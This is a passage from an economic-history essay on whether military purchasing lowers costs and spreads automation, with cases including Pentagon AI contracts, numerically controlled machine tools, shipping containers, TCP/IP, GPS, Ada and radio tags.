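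In a simpler comparison that followed the same companies over time, a 10% increase in military contracts was associated with about 0.7% more patents and 0.7% more company-funded research. The ten-year method suggested larger effects. A dollar of military sales was associated with about twice as many patents as a dollar of civilian sales. In 1981–84, the early part of Reagan's military build-up, defence accounted for 11.4% of the growth in patents per dollar of sales, although it made up about 4% of sales. Companies with more military business also filed more patents in civilian fields.

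These results support Ruttan more than his critics, but the effect may not be specific to armed forces. Draca compares the average military sale with the average civilian one, and the military buys an unusual amount of advanced equipment. A civilian customer who bought the same things might have the same effect.

Slavtchev and Wiederhold, in *Does the Technological Content of Government Demand Matter for Private R&D?*, give some reason to think that government purchases can increase private research. They studied civilian and military federal purchases in US states from 1999 to 2009, excluding research contracts. For each dollar the government moved from low-tech to high-tech industries, companies spent an extra 21 cents of their own money on research and development (R&D). To check that the purchases caused the extra research, they used changes in which states had senators on the committee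 that allocates federal money. Those senators tend to get federal money for roads and public buildings in their states, which changes the mix of purchases for reasons unrelated to local research.

Military research funding seems to have a similar effect. In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019) found that 10% more government-funded R&D in an industry or company led to 5–6% more privately funded R&D. In the version published in 2025, they use industry data from many rich countries and company data from France, and rely on changes in defence research budgets to separate cause from effect.

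Higher defence spending may reduce patenting overall when companies that get no military money are counted too. *Crowding-out Innovation* (Atanassov and Nanda, 2026) covers more than 20,000 listed American companies from 1950 to 2014. It examines unexpected jumps in defence spending, such as those that followed the start of the Korean War and the attacks of 11 September 2001. Three years after an increase of one standard deviation, companies filed 3.9% fewer patents. Atanassov and Nanda think government borrowing crowds companies out of financial markets, which fits their finding that the fall was larger among companies that had trouble raising money. They are cautious about claiming cause and effect, since wars change many things at once.

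The two sets of results are compatible. Atanassov and Nanda also find that companies in military-related industries became more inventive after the jumps in spending, as Draca's work would suggest, and that the losses were in other industries. Military buying could therefore make one technology cheaper sooner while slowing others down. Its effect on AI would depend on whether AI companies received the money or competed with the government for it.

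For AI to spread beyond the military, the inventions also have to reach other users. Schmid found that military inventions spread about as fast as civilian ones. He counted how often later patents cited each of 17,735 inventions that 35 organisations patented between 2006 and 2010. Military inventions got about 3% fewer citations than similar civilian ones, and about 10% fewer when he left out American patents, but both gaps could be due to chance. His count includes citations from other military patents, so a missile part that only later missile makers cited would still seem to have spread. He also did not measure what each invention cost to produce.

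None of these studies measured prices, which can fall sharply without new patents or stay high as patents multiply. The studies make it more plausible that military demand advances technology, but they do not directly test whether military orders lower costs along the learning curve.

There is also evidence that government buying has lost some of its influence on research. Belenzon and Cioaca matched 4,520 listed companies to $5.9 trillion of federal contracts from 1980 to 2015. They found that R&D contracts led companies to publish more scientific papers but not to file more patents. Much of the appeal of these contracts seems to have been the orders that might follow. Of the companies that won an R&D contract, 78% later received a product contract without competing for it, compared with 32% of companies that never won an R&D contract.

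That incentive weakened after reforms in the 1980s and 1990s directed agencies to buy more products that had already succeeded commercially. Among the companies studied, the share of federal contract money that went to R&D fell from 29% in 1994 to 10% in 2015. Belenzon and Cioaca argue that a government that buys proven products can no longer make up for a lack of private customers. The Pentagon's purchases of AI models fit this newer pattern.

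### AI models

When the Pentagon announced contracts with Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI in July 2025, the official in charge spoke of "leveraging commercially available solutions" (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). The contracts are worth up to $200 million each, or at most $800 million in total.

The $800 million is small by the industry's standards. It would make up at least 10% of the four companies' AI spending only if they spent $8 billion or less between them. Google's parent company, Alphabet, alone reported more than $50 billion of capital spending in 2024, much of it on servers and data centres, and AI investment has grown a great deal since. Google's contract, if paid in full within a year, would equal about 0.4% of that $50 billion.

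Military spending on AI has probably risen too. Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (2026) reports significant growth in federal AI contracts. Details are hard to get. The Intercept had to sue for the records behind *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026), which describes the military's dealings with the four companies. But the conclusion does not depend on exact sums, because even ten times the 2025 ceilings would be $8 billion, less than a sixth of what Alphabet alone invested in 2024.

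These are shares of spending, not of units made, so they do not translate directly into the learning-curve table. An AI model hardly has "units" at all, because most of the expense comes from training it and running the computers that answer requests, while another copy costs almost nothing. This makes a model more like the design of the 707 than like a transistor, and a large customer could help by covering development costs. But Boeing needed that help before it had a jet to sell. The AI companies already had paying customers when the Pentagon signed these contracts, so the military did not open the market.

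More military buying could even make AI more expensive for a while. Schmid cites earlier research by Frank Lichtenberg, who argued that military projects bid up the price of scarce researchers and equipment, leading some civilian companies to give up on research. Advanced chips and AI engineers are similarly scarce. At the Pentagon's present share of spending, though, neither this effect nor the savings from extra output are likely to be large. Military money would matter more if commercial demand for AI fell sharply, because an AI company with few other customers would value a guaranteed buyer.

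In 2006, Ruttan doubted that defence would produce another technology as important as the computer, and the Pentagon's small share of AI spending fits that view. Military purchases had fallen to less than half of their 1985 peak, mergers had cut the number of very large American defence contractors from fifteen to four, and the armed forces had turned to short-term needs. He also thought private investors were too impatient to take over the military's role, which looks wrong for AI, since private money has paid for most of its recent growth.

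Ruttan acknowledged that such forecasts are hard. The Pentagon's research agency had been funding AI since the early 1960s, yet he admits that if he had been writing in the mid-1970s, he would have seen little or no commercial promise in that work. So military money helped AI when hardly anyone else had a use for it. That support may have brought today's models forward by years, but it is no reason to think that the Pentagon's current orders make them much cheaper.

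### Drones and secure networks

Military buying is more likely to lower costs where armed forces buy a large share of the output and civilians want nearly the same product at a lower price. Drones that can fly without a pilot's constant control may be such a product. The war in Ukraine has created a huge demand for drones that keep flying when jamming cuts the radio link, an ability few civilians have paid for. But drones used to inspect mines or tunnels also lose their signal. If wartime orders made the sensors, onboard computers and navigation software cheap, inspection companies might well buy them.

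Other military features would be of little use to a mine inspector, who does not need software that can tell a real tank from an inflatable one and would not want to pay for a drone hardened against attack. Small civilian drones are already common, so military orders would mainly affect the price of the parts that make a drone more autonomous. The number of drones at the front does not show whether the war has made those parts cheaper. That would require data on their prices.

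If autonomous drones do get cheaper, buyers will get equipment that is built to make some decisions itself. For example, a drone may finish its flight without human approval when the link fails, and the buyer would have to switch that function off to keep a person in control. A bank that buys a language model can decide to use it only for advice. Cheap autonomous drones would therefore put more pressure on civilian limits on automation than cheap chatbots would.

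The military may also lower the cost of using AI on secret or confidential material. Running a frontier model on a classified network takes special engineering and security checks, and a company must pay for much of this once, before serving its first customer. The Pentagon has given several suppliers a reason to do this work. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that in September 2026 the Pentagon was about to finish moving all its classified AI work away from Anthropic, and that officials described early deployments of frontier models tuned for military use. If the replacements come from more than one company, the effect could resemble second sourcing in the 1950s, with several firms learning to do what one firm did before.

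Some banks, hospitals and law firms may have kept AI away from their confidential files because they did not trust an outside service. They need less protection against foreign spies than the Pentagon does, so a simpler version of the military product might suit them. Even a fairly small military budget could have a real effect here, because it would pay for engineering that civilian customers had not yet paid for. A hospital could then afford to run the software on patient records, but its managers would still have to decide whether a doctor reads the records too.

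## Numerically controlled machine tools, the closest precedent

Numerically controlled machine tools show what can happen when the military pays for automation itself. In the 1950s the US Air Force paid engineers to develop machines that cut metal by following coded instructions instead of being guided by a machinist, and then paid its contractors to use them. Civilian factories later automated the same work with cheaper versions of those machines. Buying such a machine often took skilled decisions away from workers. Military money also made transistors, lasers and jets cheaper or available sooner, but buying those did not in itself have that effect.

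### The machinist's job

Machine tools such as lathes and drills cut or bend metal into parts. Skilled machinists used to read an engineer's drawing and turn the wheels and levers by hand, as Boustan, Choi and Clingingsmith (2022) describe in *Computerized Machine Tools and the Transformation of US Manufacturing*. Machinists also chose the order and speed of the cuts, stopped to measure, and made small corrections as the tool wore down. Much of this depended on unwritten knowledge of how the metal should look, sound and smell.

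Numerical control separates planning a part from machining it. A programmer in an office works through the whole part on paper and turns every movement of the machine into numbers. A punched tape carries the numbers to a control unit, which drives the motors that move the cutter. Somebody still has to load the metal and watch. The historian David Noble's *Forces of Production* (2011, first published in 1984) recounts the method's history. One early example is a lathe that Arma, a maker of naval gunfire controls, demonstrated in 1950. It made in four minutes a part that took a skilled machinist thirty, though preparing the tape took much longer than Arma's designer, Frederick Cunningham, suggested. Cunningham noted that a person could run the lathe without knowing what it would do next.

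General Electric (GE) had shown a different method, record-playback, in 1947. An operator made the first part by hand while a magnetic tape recorded the machine's movements, and the machine then repeated them from the tape to within a thousandth of an inch. Noble compares numerical control to the Jacquard loom, which wove patterns that a designer had worked out on graph paper and punched into cards. Record-playback was more like a player piano reproducing a pianist's performance.

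The difference mattered because factories constantly need new parts. Under record-playback, the company would have needed a good machinist to make a new recording for each new part or design change. But GE was not trying to protect machinists' jobs. Its engineers expected one excellent machinist's tape to run many machines, with lower-paid operators loading the metal. The method would still have relied on machinists' skill, but it would probably have employed fewer of them.

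### The Air Force creates a market

In June 1949 the Air Force gave John Parsons a contract for an automatic contour-cutting machine, as Hanna (2023) recounts in *Firms Begin Replacing Skilled Laborers with Automated Tools*. Parsons ran a Michigan company that made helicopter rotor blades. He first planned a machine that would follow taped commands to drill holes along the edge of the shape, after which workers would sand off what was left. He hired a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to do part of the work. MIT developed a more ambitious machine that cut continuous curves, and took over the project. The Air Force funded MIT's work on the technology until 1959.

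MIT demonstrated its milling machine in September 1952, but hardly anyone wanted to buy one. According to Jack Rosenberg, who designed a later control system, no aerospace company had been willing to risk its own money on the technology by 1955. Machine tool builders also held back, because they knew little about electronics and feared that any design would soon be out of date.

William Webster and other enthusiasts in the Air Force then made up for the lack of customers by using the Air Force's existing plan to stockpile machine tools for the next war. Most of the big ones were to be tracer machines, which copy a physical template. Webster's group changed the orders to numerical control and arranged to put the machines in contractors' factories instead of in storage. When only three such systems existed, the Air Force ordered 63 new machines and paid to convert 42 old ones. It also paid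 the contractors to learn to use and maintain them. Rosenberg estimated that this brought public spending on numerical control to more than $62 million, and he put the cost of APT, the main programming language, at at least $33 million in public and private money. Machine-tool companies that had shown little interest then rushed to develop controls.

The machines performed badly in their first years. Noble reports that they stood idle about 80% of the time in 1959, partly because they broke down and partly because programmers could not prepare tapes fast enough. Bad programming, operation or maintenance tore several of them apart. Factory machinists often had good reason to distrust the programs, but Parsons's engineer Frank Stulen remembered hearing that the MIT team preferred to have law students run its machine, because machinists "would not trust the numbers" and would tinker with it.

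### How cost-plus contracts sheltered the machines

An ordinary business would have had trouble surviving such a purchase, but the aircraft industry could survive it because much of its revenue came from cost-plus contracts, under which the government repays a supplier's costs and adds a fee.

Suppose a part costs $100 to make by hand and $130 on an unreliable new machine. A company that has agreed to a fixed price of $110 earns $10 by hand and loses $20 if it automates. Under a cost-plus contract with a fixed fee of $8, it earns $8 either way. If the fee is 8% of costs, the company earns $8 by hand and $10.40 with the machine, so it earns more by using the more expensive method.

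A. S. Thomas, who sold a simpler programming system, told a Senate committee in 1971 that the big aerospace companies had no incentive to be economical because their profits were generally a percentage of their costs. Thomas was not neutral, since he had lost government contracts for using his own system instead of APT. But a 1975 study by the General Accounting Office, which audits federal spending, also found that defence plants often had more elaborate equipment than their work required.

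This shelter probably kept numerical control going when paying customers would have given up on it. It also gave the first users little reason to ask for the cheaper machine that everyone else needed.

### Why civilian factories waited

In 1958 the business magazine *Dun's Review* predicted that numerically controlled machines would make up half of the machine tools manufactured by 1963. In 1973 they still made up less than 1% of the machine tools in use. About 5,000 numerically controlled machines that followed continuous curves existed in 1971, and well over 90% of them were in aircraft and related firms. 95% of small businesses did not own a numerically controlled machine of any kind.

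American companies did make simpler models. Positioning machines, which move a tool to a point and drill or bore there, outsold the curve-cutting type by about ten to one in the 1960s, though no Air Force programme supported them. Bendix, one of the main suppliers of military systems, turned to this market only in the mid-1960s. One of its managers admitted that its earlier product had been "a research tool we tried to produce".

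In the late 1960s, Japanese makers, with support from their country's trade ministry, designed the machines that opened the wider market. American machines had sensors that checked the position of the cutting edge so the control unit could correct any error. Japanese makers left out these expensive sensors and relied on the tool moving as instructed. This made their machines much cheaper but too imprecise for aircraft, which did not matter to the small and medium-sized Japanese firms that bought them. According to Noble, by 1973 the Japanese company Fujitsu Fanuc was building more numerically controlled machines for the commercial market than all American makers combined.

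Microprocessors replaced purpose-built electronics in the mid-1970s. They lowered costs again, made the machines easier to adapt, and made accurate sensor-based control cheap, so buyers no longer had to choose between a low price and precision. American makers were slower to switch. Boustan and colleagues report that by 1981 Japan had more than 60% of the world market for computerised lathes, while the United States had only about 10%.

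Noble thinks that the Air Force delayed civilian use by pushing the industry toward complicated machines. That is plausible for the 1960s, when Bendix and others were designing for military rather than civilian customers. It explains less about the early 1950s, when civilian demand was weak even for a simple machine. Arma's lathe was simple and meant for ordinary small-batch work, but it brought in hundreds of inquiries and no orders. Arma then dropped the project, partly because the Korean War had filled its order book with Navy work, which gave it less reason to wait for civilian demand.

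### Control or cost

Noble argues that industry chose numerical control over record-playback because of the interests of the people involved, and that cost had little to do with it. In his account, the Air Force wanted parts with complex shapes, and tapes that would work in any plant so that it could move production in wartime. The engineers at MIT were fascinated by computers, and factory managers wanted power over their workers.

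Noble's best evidence comes from GE, which lost a 1946 strike that closed all its plants. When GE demonstrated record-playback a year later, visitors from industry disliked the system's reliance on machinists to make the tapes. Earl Troup, who worked on GE's industrial applications, later explained that record-playback left the machinist in charge of speeds and output, while numerical control put management in charge, and asked, "Why shouldn't we have control over it?"

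The history of another system, Specialmatic, supports the same point. F. P. Caruthers, an engineer on Long Island, designed it so that machine operators could do their own programming. They slotted ready-made steel keys into a reader in whatever order the part required and set the speeds with dials. L. A. Leifer, an engineer at a machine-tool company that looked at the system, listed leaving such decisions to the operator among its "unfavorable features." Caruthers also tried unsuccessfully to interest a senior United Auto Workers official in it at a trade show in 1960.

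But GE's engineers also remembered more ordinary reasons why record-playback failed. The system had about two hundred electronic tubes, was unfinished, and copied any errors in the original. GE offered it only to companies that built machine tools, never to the factories that might have used it. It could also make only shapes that a machinist could make first, so it could not really compete for the Air Force's most difficult parts. Noble answers that machinists could already do more than 90% of metalworking jobs. The Air Force could have had a good technical reason for its choice, and the rest of industry could still have ended up with a method designed for the Air Force's parts.

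A shortage of machinists is another possible motive. The Bureau of Labor Statistics warned in 1947 that the supply was shrinking, and a 1952 study blamed retirements, lower immigration from Europe and too few apprenticeships, according to Hanna. Managers who could not find enough machinists had a reason to want numerical control even if they had no wish to dominate them, though record-playback would also have let fewer machinists do the same work.

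Historians have disagreed about how far to trust Noble's account. He lacked important Air Force records, which had been destroyed before he began his research, and he meant the book as a contribution to the labour movement. *David F. Noble* (2011), a memorial essay in *Technology and Culture*, describes a polarised reception. Carroll Pursell predicted that the book would become a classic. David Brody, a labour historian who shared Noble's interest in workers' control, found it dogmatic and pointed to a gap between what the military wanted and what companies wanted.

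If Brody is right that managers wanted to take decisions away from machinists anyway, civilian industry might have automated in much the same way without the Air Force. GE's visitors turned down record-playback years before the Air Force placed its bulk order. The evidence that the military brought numerical control into use early is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it made civilian managers want to do without skilled workers.

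### The view from small shops

The journalist James Fallows reviewed Noble's book for The New York Review of Books in September 1984. He admired the history but doubted that numerical control "almost inevitably" takes skill away from workers. B. Kuttner, president of a Michigan company called Computer Tool and Die Systems, objected more strongly in a letter to the magazine. He wrote that about 90% of numerically controlled machines were in job shops, which make small batches of parts to order, and that most companies in the trade had fewer than ten employees. In these shops, he said, the person on the shop floor still ran the process and planned how the machine would remove the metal. He had never seen a shop adopt the technology successfully without an experienced machinist in charge. He accepted that aerospace companies had separated programming from cutting, but thought they were atypical.

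Fallows replied that Kuttner's figures did not match any he had seen. In a 1983 survey by the trade magazine *American Machinist*, plants with more than 100 employees had 60% of the numerically controlled machines, but they also had 60% of all machine tools, so small plants had a proportionate share of the new machines. Ten years earlier, shops with fewer than 100 employees had owned only 22% of the numerically controlled machines. Kuttner was probably wrong about 1984, but small shops were catching up quickly as prices fell, and much of what Noble described happened before they could afford the machines.

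Kuttner's testimony about who did the programming is one man's experience, and later research is mixed. Boustan and colleagues cite one study in which machine shops that computerised replaced machinists with less skilled machine tenders, and another in which plants with computerised tools asked for more skill from new operators. The same type of machine seems to have been used with both less skilled and more skilled workers.

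### What computerised tools did to jobs

The main difficulty in measuring the effects of these tools is that companies choose when to buy them. A growing industry might buy new machines and hire more people at the same time, and it would then look as if the machines had created the jobs. Boustan and colleagues avoid most of this problem by estimating how exposed an industry was to the technology, whatever it actually bought. They start with a 1958 survey of the tools in American metalworking plants, taken before computerised tools spread. They then use export records from Japan, Germany and Italy to see when each type of tool went over to computer control. The formula is:

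E(j,t) = Σₖ s(k,j) × c(k,t)

Here s(k,j) is the share of tool type k in the value of industry j's tools in 1958, and c(k,t) is the computerised share of that type's exports from 1971 to year t. Suppose computerised models made up 80% of lathe exports and 20% of press exports over that period. An industry whose 1958 tools were four-fifths lathes and one-fifth presses would have an exposure of 68%, and one with the opposite mix would have 32%.

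The measure tracks the actual spread of the tools fairly well, with a correlation of 0.74 in the three years for which a direct count exists. One weakness is that the United States took about 40% of Japan's machine-tool exports, so American demand could have influenced what Japan made. Boustan and colleagues respond that Japanese makers designed mainly for customers at home.

Aircraft makers were among the most exposed because they used many boring and milling machines, which became computer-controlled early. Car makers were among the least exposed. The table shows the average change when an industry's exposure rose by ten percentage points, roughly the gap between those two industries in 1990. The percentages are converted from the results in the June 2024 version of the study.

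| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| Capital spending | 15% higher |
| Value added per worker | 9% higher |
| Share of value added paid to workers | 1.6 percentage points lower |
| Production workers | 11% fewer |
| All employees | 6% fewer, which could be chance |
| Employees with no education beyond high school | 14–21% fewer |
| Employees with a college degree | 19% more |

Some workers in exposed industries went back to school for two-year or four-year degrees, and colleges expanded the relevant courses. In the places most affected, men's job gains in other manufacturing and in retail and wholesale trade made up for the losses in metalworking. Those losses fell mainly on non-union workers. Boustan and colleagues suggest that unionised companies either bought the tools more slowly or cut staff more gradually.

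The study's conclusions have changed. *Automation After the Assembly Line*, the October 2022 version, reported that total employment rose by 25% for each ten points of exposure, with the largest gains in union jobs. In the abstract of the latest version, published in *The Review of Economics and Statistics*, Boustan and colleagues (2025) report that production jobs fell and that unions shielded their members from the losses. Both versions report higher productivity and the return to school.

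Part of the change may come from how the researchers counted workers. The 2022 version took total employment from a household survey of men, while the 2024 version used the Census of Manufactures, which leaves out people at separate headquarters and support sites. Many of the new jobs for graduates may have been at those sites. The loss of production jobs seems well supported, but the effect on total employment in these industries is still uncertain.

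None of this measures the Air Force's effect, because the study deliberately leaves out American toolmakers and follows machines that foreign companies developed mainly for civilian customers. It shows what happened once automation became affordable, more than a decade after the military paid for the first machines.

### The four steps in this case

The exempt sector was clearly ahead. The aircraft company Glenn Martin put an MIT-type machine into regular production in 1957, with Air Force money, when most civilian shops had nothing like it. Contractors needed parts that were hard to make, and they had a customer who would pay for the failures. Today's armed forces also have money and an unusual need, but they buy AI models that civilians already use, so they are unlikely to get as long a head start except on tasks that civilians avoid.

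The second step held only in part. Knowledge spread early, with *Scientific American* publishing long articles by the MIT engineers in September 1952. By 1971 large contractors were also pressing their suppliers to adopt numerical control. But low prices did not reach civilian buyers. Air Force orders may have made one elaborate design cheaper to build as manufacturers gained experience, but most civilian buyers wanted a different product. A military version of an AI system could have the same problem if it needs features that a bank or hospital will not pay for.

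Automation itself did spread, because a buyer of these machines could hardly avoid it. The Air Force also promoted it directly in a mid-1960s film for company managers, *Modern Manufacturing: A Command Performance*. In the film, an executive reads out a part's specifications at his desk and the factory makes it with no further human help. The narrator praises the method for eliminating "human error". Kuttner's small shops bought the equipment but left the planning to their machinists. Numerical control also delegates less than the AI systems at issue here. It moved decisions from the machinist to another person, the programmer, who specified every cut in advance. An AI system that ranks loan applications makes judgements that nobody has specified one by one.

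The fourth step is the hardest to test, because no law required a machinist to guide the cutter. Union agreements were the nearest thing to a civilian limit. In 1968 Erik Christenson, a consultant to Britain's Trades Union Congress, found that machinists had kept control of the work, and their pay scale, only where they programmed the machines by hand or by record-playback. Unions could argue that programming by these methods was still a machinist's job. With numerical control, managers could say that programming was a new kind of work outside the union's rules, so they could move the decisions off the shop floor without breaking or renegotiating an agreement. A hospital could do something similar if a rule required a doctor to make each diagnosis but did not mention software that decides which patients the doctor sees.

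## Technical standards that spread from military purchasing

Small factories could ignore the Air Force's preferences in machine tools because their machines did not have to work with anyone else's. Operators of ports and computer networks have less freedom, since cranes have to grip whatever containers arrive and computers can exchange messages only if they follow the same rules. Everyone gains from settling on one technical standard, even one that nobody thinks ideal, and a buyer as large as the Pentagon can sometimes influence which one is adopted.

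### How a buyer's specification spreads

Suppose a company sells a scheduling program to 100,000 civilian customers a year, and the Pentagon will buy it only with an extra security feature that costs $2 a copy. Keeping a separate civilian version without the feature would cost $500,000 a year. Giving the feature to everyone costs only $200,000, so the company redesigns the program once and all its customers get the military version. At $10 a copy the feature would cost $1 million, and the company would do better to keep two versions. In general, a supplier uses one design for everybody when

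d × N < F

where d is the extra cost per civilian unit, N is the number of civilian units and F is the cost of keeping a separate civilian version. Numerically controlled machine tools failed this test, because the precision that aircraft makers needed was too expensive to give to everyone.

For software, d is often close to zero, which favours a single version. But F can also be close to zero if the feature is a setting that the supplier can switch off for civilians. The default setting then matters a lot, because many customers never change it.

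Flow-down clauses require a main contractor to put a Pentagon requirement in its contracts with suppliers, which must do the same with their own suppliers. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which the Pentagon began writing into contracts in November 2025, works this way. A small firm that makes brackets for a fighter jet may have to meet 110 security requirements if it handles sensitive drawings, even if it has never dealt with the Pentagon.

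If a supplier applies the security requirements in a flow-down clause to its whole office, its civilian customers' files become safer too. But it can also keep military drawings on a separate system and leave everything else alone, which is often cheaper. The clause reliably affects the supplier's military work, but whether it also affects the civilian work depends on which option costs less.

### Shipping containers

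A typical cargo ship in the 1950s carried about 200,000 crates, bags and barrels, and dockworkers stowed each one by hand. In 1956 Malcom McLean, the owner of an American trucking company, sent 58 truck bodies from Newark to Houston on the deck of a tanker. His shipping line, Sea-Land, soon carried containers along the American coast and to Puerto Rico.

The US military became a major customer a decade later, when its supply lines to Vietnam were in chaos. Levinson (2006) recounts in *The Box* that many officers did not want to use container ships, but McLean persisted and won contracts to supply the troops. Sea-Land earned $450 million from the Defense Department between 1967 and 1973, and Vietnam contracts made up 30% of its sales in the peak year.

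The contracts also helped open a civilian route. The military's payments for the trip to Vietnam covered the cost of the whole voyage, and the ships returned nearly empty. McLean had them stop in Japan to pick up televisions and stereos, which Sea-Land could carry at a profit even with very little cargo.

However, a competitor, Matson, carried containers across the Pacific from Japan before Sea-Land did. Matson got US government approval for its service in February 1966 and started it in September 1967, more than a year before Sea-Land's ships began calling at Yokohama. By the end of 1968, seven companies were competing for the eastbound cargo. The war made it cheaper for Sea-Land to enter a route that others were already opening.

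The military's own review of its supply operations also describes the military following commercial shipping. The Joint Logistics Review Board's *Containerization* (1970) estimated that American industry had invested several billion dollars in container ships and equipment since 1966. The board concluded that the military would have to use containers because conventional cargo ships were disappearing. About two-thirds of the dry cargo shipped to Vietnam by sea would have fitted in containers, but only a small share travelled that way.

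The Vietnam contracts probably did not set the standard size either. In *One Book Explains the Rise of Globalization*, Orszag credits the war with solving the problem of incompatible containers, because the military's preferred 20-foot size became the norm. But the ships that Sea-Land sent to Vietnam carried 35-foot containers, according to the board. That length was not among the standard sizes adopted in 1965, so if anything, the contracts helped keep a non-standard size in use.

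There is a stronger case that the Navy influenced container design nine years before those contracts. In 1958, American transport companies began discussing a common design at the Navy's request, according to Levinson's *The Now-Ubiquitous Shipping Container Was an Idea Before Its Time* in Smithsonian magazine. The Navy worried that in a war it might have to rely on ships and containers that did not fit each other. The talks lasted a decade, until McLean let the whole industry use Sea-Land's patents royalty-free so that every container could have the same corner fittings.

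Containers did bring automation to ports. The board put port labour at 0.96 hours per ton of cargo (measured by volume) on conventional ships and 0.05 hours with containers, a fall of about 95%. Dockworkers' unions anticipated this and went on strike repeatedly, but in the early 1960s they accepted agreements that paid displaced workers. These commercial agreements overcame the strongest civilian resistance to containers several years before Sea-Land sailed to Vietnam.

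### The internet's protocols

The Pentagon had more influence on TCP/IP, the rules that computers on the internet use to exchange data. In December 1978, a senior official complained in the Department of Defense's *Host-to-Host Protocols for Data Communications Networks* that the department was running and building several networks without making sure they could work together. In January 1980, the department adopted TCP/IP as a military standard. Civilian companies could use the rules too, because the engineer Jon Postel published them in an open series of technical notes, according to History of Computer Communications' *TCP/IP and XNS*.

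The ARPANET, a research network that the Pentagon had funded since the 1960s, still ran on an older protocol called NCP. *NCP/TCP Transition Plan* (Postel, 1981) set 1 January 1983 as the date for a complete switch to TCP/IP. Any computer that had not converted by then would lose access to the network (Internet Society, 2016). Some probably missed the deadline, since Bärwolff (2009), in *NCP to TCP/IP Transition*, infers from progress reports that the work lasted until mid-1983.

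Postel's plan shows why the department wanted a firm date. While both NCP and TCP/IP were in use, a person who wanted a file from a computer that used the other protocol had to log in to a relay machine, copy the file there, log out, and fetch it from the relay. Postel roughly estimated the burden on the relays by multiplying the number of computers that used only NCP by the number that used only TCP/IP. He expected 85 of one and 45 of the other in September 1982, which gave a figure of 3,825. After the switch, the figure would be zero and nobody would have to move files by hand.

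Postel expected only about 250 computers to be on the network by then, far too few to create a market. The Pentagon's money did more to spread TCP/IP than its deadline did. History of Computer Communications' *The Department of Defense* describes how the Pentagon paid universities and a contractor to write TCP/IP software for popular operating systems, including Berkeley's version of Unix. Bill Joy, who had built TCP/IP into Berkeley Unix, then helped found Sun Microsystems, whose workstations came with Berkeley Unix and networking already installed, according to the Computer History Museum's *Internet History of 1980s*. Companies that bought these workstations therefore got the military's protocol even if they hadn't asked for it.

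TCP/IP also had a rival with much stronger official support, a set of protocols called Open Systems Interconnection (OSI). Most European governments preferred OSI, and the US Commerce Department backed a rule requiring it on computers the government bought (Internet Hall of Fame, 2015). In 1985 a National Research Council committee advised even the Pentagon to move eventually to OSI alone, and an assistant secretary of defense endorsed the move, to begin once commercial products were available.

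Products based on the rival OSI standards were too slow to arrive. By 1987 more than 140 companies were selling or developing TCP/IP products, while a marketing manager at the network company Ungermann-Bass complained that OSI had "no product". The number of computers on the TCP/IP internet rose from 1,961 in October 1985 to 56,000 three years later. The Pentagon had helped TCP/IP most by paying for working software, and its later preference for OSI could not undo the effect of that funding.

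### GPS

The Global Positioning System (GPS) spread without any pressure on suppliers. The Air Force launched the first satellite in 1978 for the US military and some allies. The War Department's *12 Military Innovations That Are Now Everyday Parts of Society* recounts that President Reagan opened the system to civilians in 1983, after Soviet fighters shot down a South Korean airliner that had strayed off course. The system reached its full 24 satellites in the mid-1990s. The government publishes a description of the civilian signal, and any company can build a receiver without paying a fee.

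At first, under a policy called Selective Availability, the Pentagon deliberately added errors to the civilian GPS signal that could put a receiver off by about 100 metres. Only military receivers could remove them. During the Gulf War the military ran short of its own receivers and bought civilian ones for its troops, so it turned the errors off. It later turned them back on. In the 1990s the US Coast Guard paid for radio beacons that sent ships corrections for the errors the Pentagon was adding. President Clinton ended the policy in May 2000, and civilian receivers immediately became roughly ten times more accurate.

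Selective Availability made civilian GPS less accurate for the sake of the military, so it is only a loose parallel to a civilian limit on AI. But it was hard to maintain once civilians knew that a better signal existed and had found ways around the restriction. A hospital that knew the army was using a less restricted version of the same software might press for that version.

GPS also shows that a technical standard can do little to determine which decisions people delegate to machines. The signal lets a receiver calculate its position. Civilian companies wrote the software that chooses a driver's route, and they could have sold devices that only showed a position on a map.

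### Ada

In the 1970s the Pentagon was paying for software in at least 450 programming languages and dialects, by one widely cited estimate, and often only a system's original developer could maintain it. The department responded with a new language, Ada, designed for software inside weapons and other critical equipment. The Pentagon required Ada for new mission-critical software in 1983 and for most other software in 1987, and hoped that civilian companies would adopt it too.

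Ada, the programming language developed for the U.S. Department of Defense, was not widely adopted. According to the National Research Council's *Ada and Beyond* (1997), it accounted for about 2% of computer applications in the United States, and fewer than 5% of professional programmers used it. The committee that wrote the report included representatives of two companies that sold Ada products, so it had no obvious reason to understate the language's use.

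Ada's main problem was that it lacked good compilers, the programs that turn code into instructions a machine can run, for several years after its debut in 1980. Compilers were much harder to write for Ada than for its rival C, and the early ones were slow, unreliable and expensive. Many organisations tried Ada in the mid-1980s, rejected it and invested in other languages. By the time Ada's compilers had caught up, these organisations had little reason to reconsider.

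Ada's military connections further hindered its civilian adoption. Export controls restricted the technology for a time, and the Pentagon paid for tools that suited its own contractors. Publicity about the military connections may have put off academics. Only 6 of the 53 leading American computer science programmes offered a course in Ada, so most graduates started their first jobs knowing other languages.

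The Pentagon could not even make its own projects comply. Only a third of its mission-critical code in conventional programming languages was in Ada, and 22% was in C, which had never been on the list of approved languages. Projects were supposed to request a waiver to use a language other than Ada. The department approved most requests but had granted only 31 waivers since 1992, so the committee concluded that many projects had ignored the rule. Others used Ada where it made little sense because their managers thought asking for a waiver would look bad.

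Ada found civilian users in commercial aviation, medical instruments and process control, where a software error can kill someone. The Pentagon dropped its Ada mandate in 1997, and some vendors welcomed the change. *Ada business rebounds in post-mandate software world*, an article in Military & Aerospace Electronics, reports that Ben Brosgol of Aonix thought the language was better off standing "on its own two feet" and said that new interest was coming from commercial customers. Aonix sold Ada tools, so Brosgol had a commercial interest in being optimistic.

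### Radio tags

Two very large buyers promoted radio-frequency identification (RFID). In June 2003 Walmart asked its 100 biggest suppliers to put radio tags on cases and pallets by January 2005. The Pentagon announced a similar policy that October, with the same starting date for new contracts. A scanner can read a radio tag without a worker finding the label and pointing a barcode reader at it, so the tags could automate much of the work of tracking stock.

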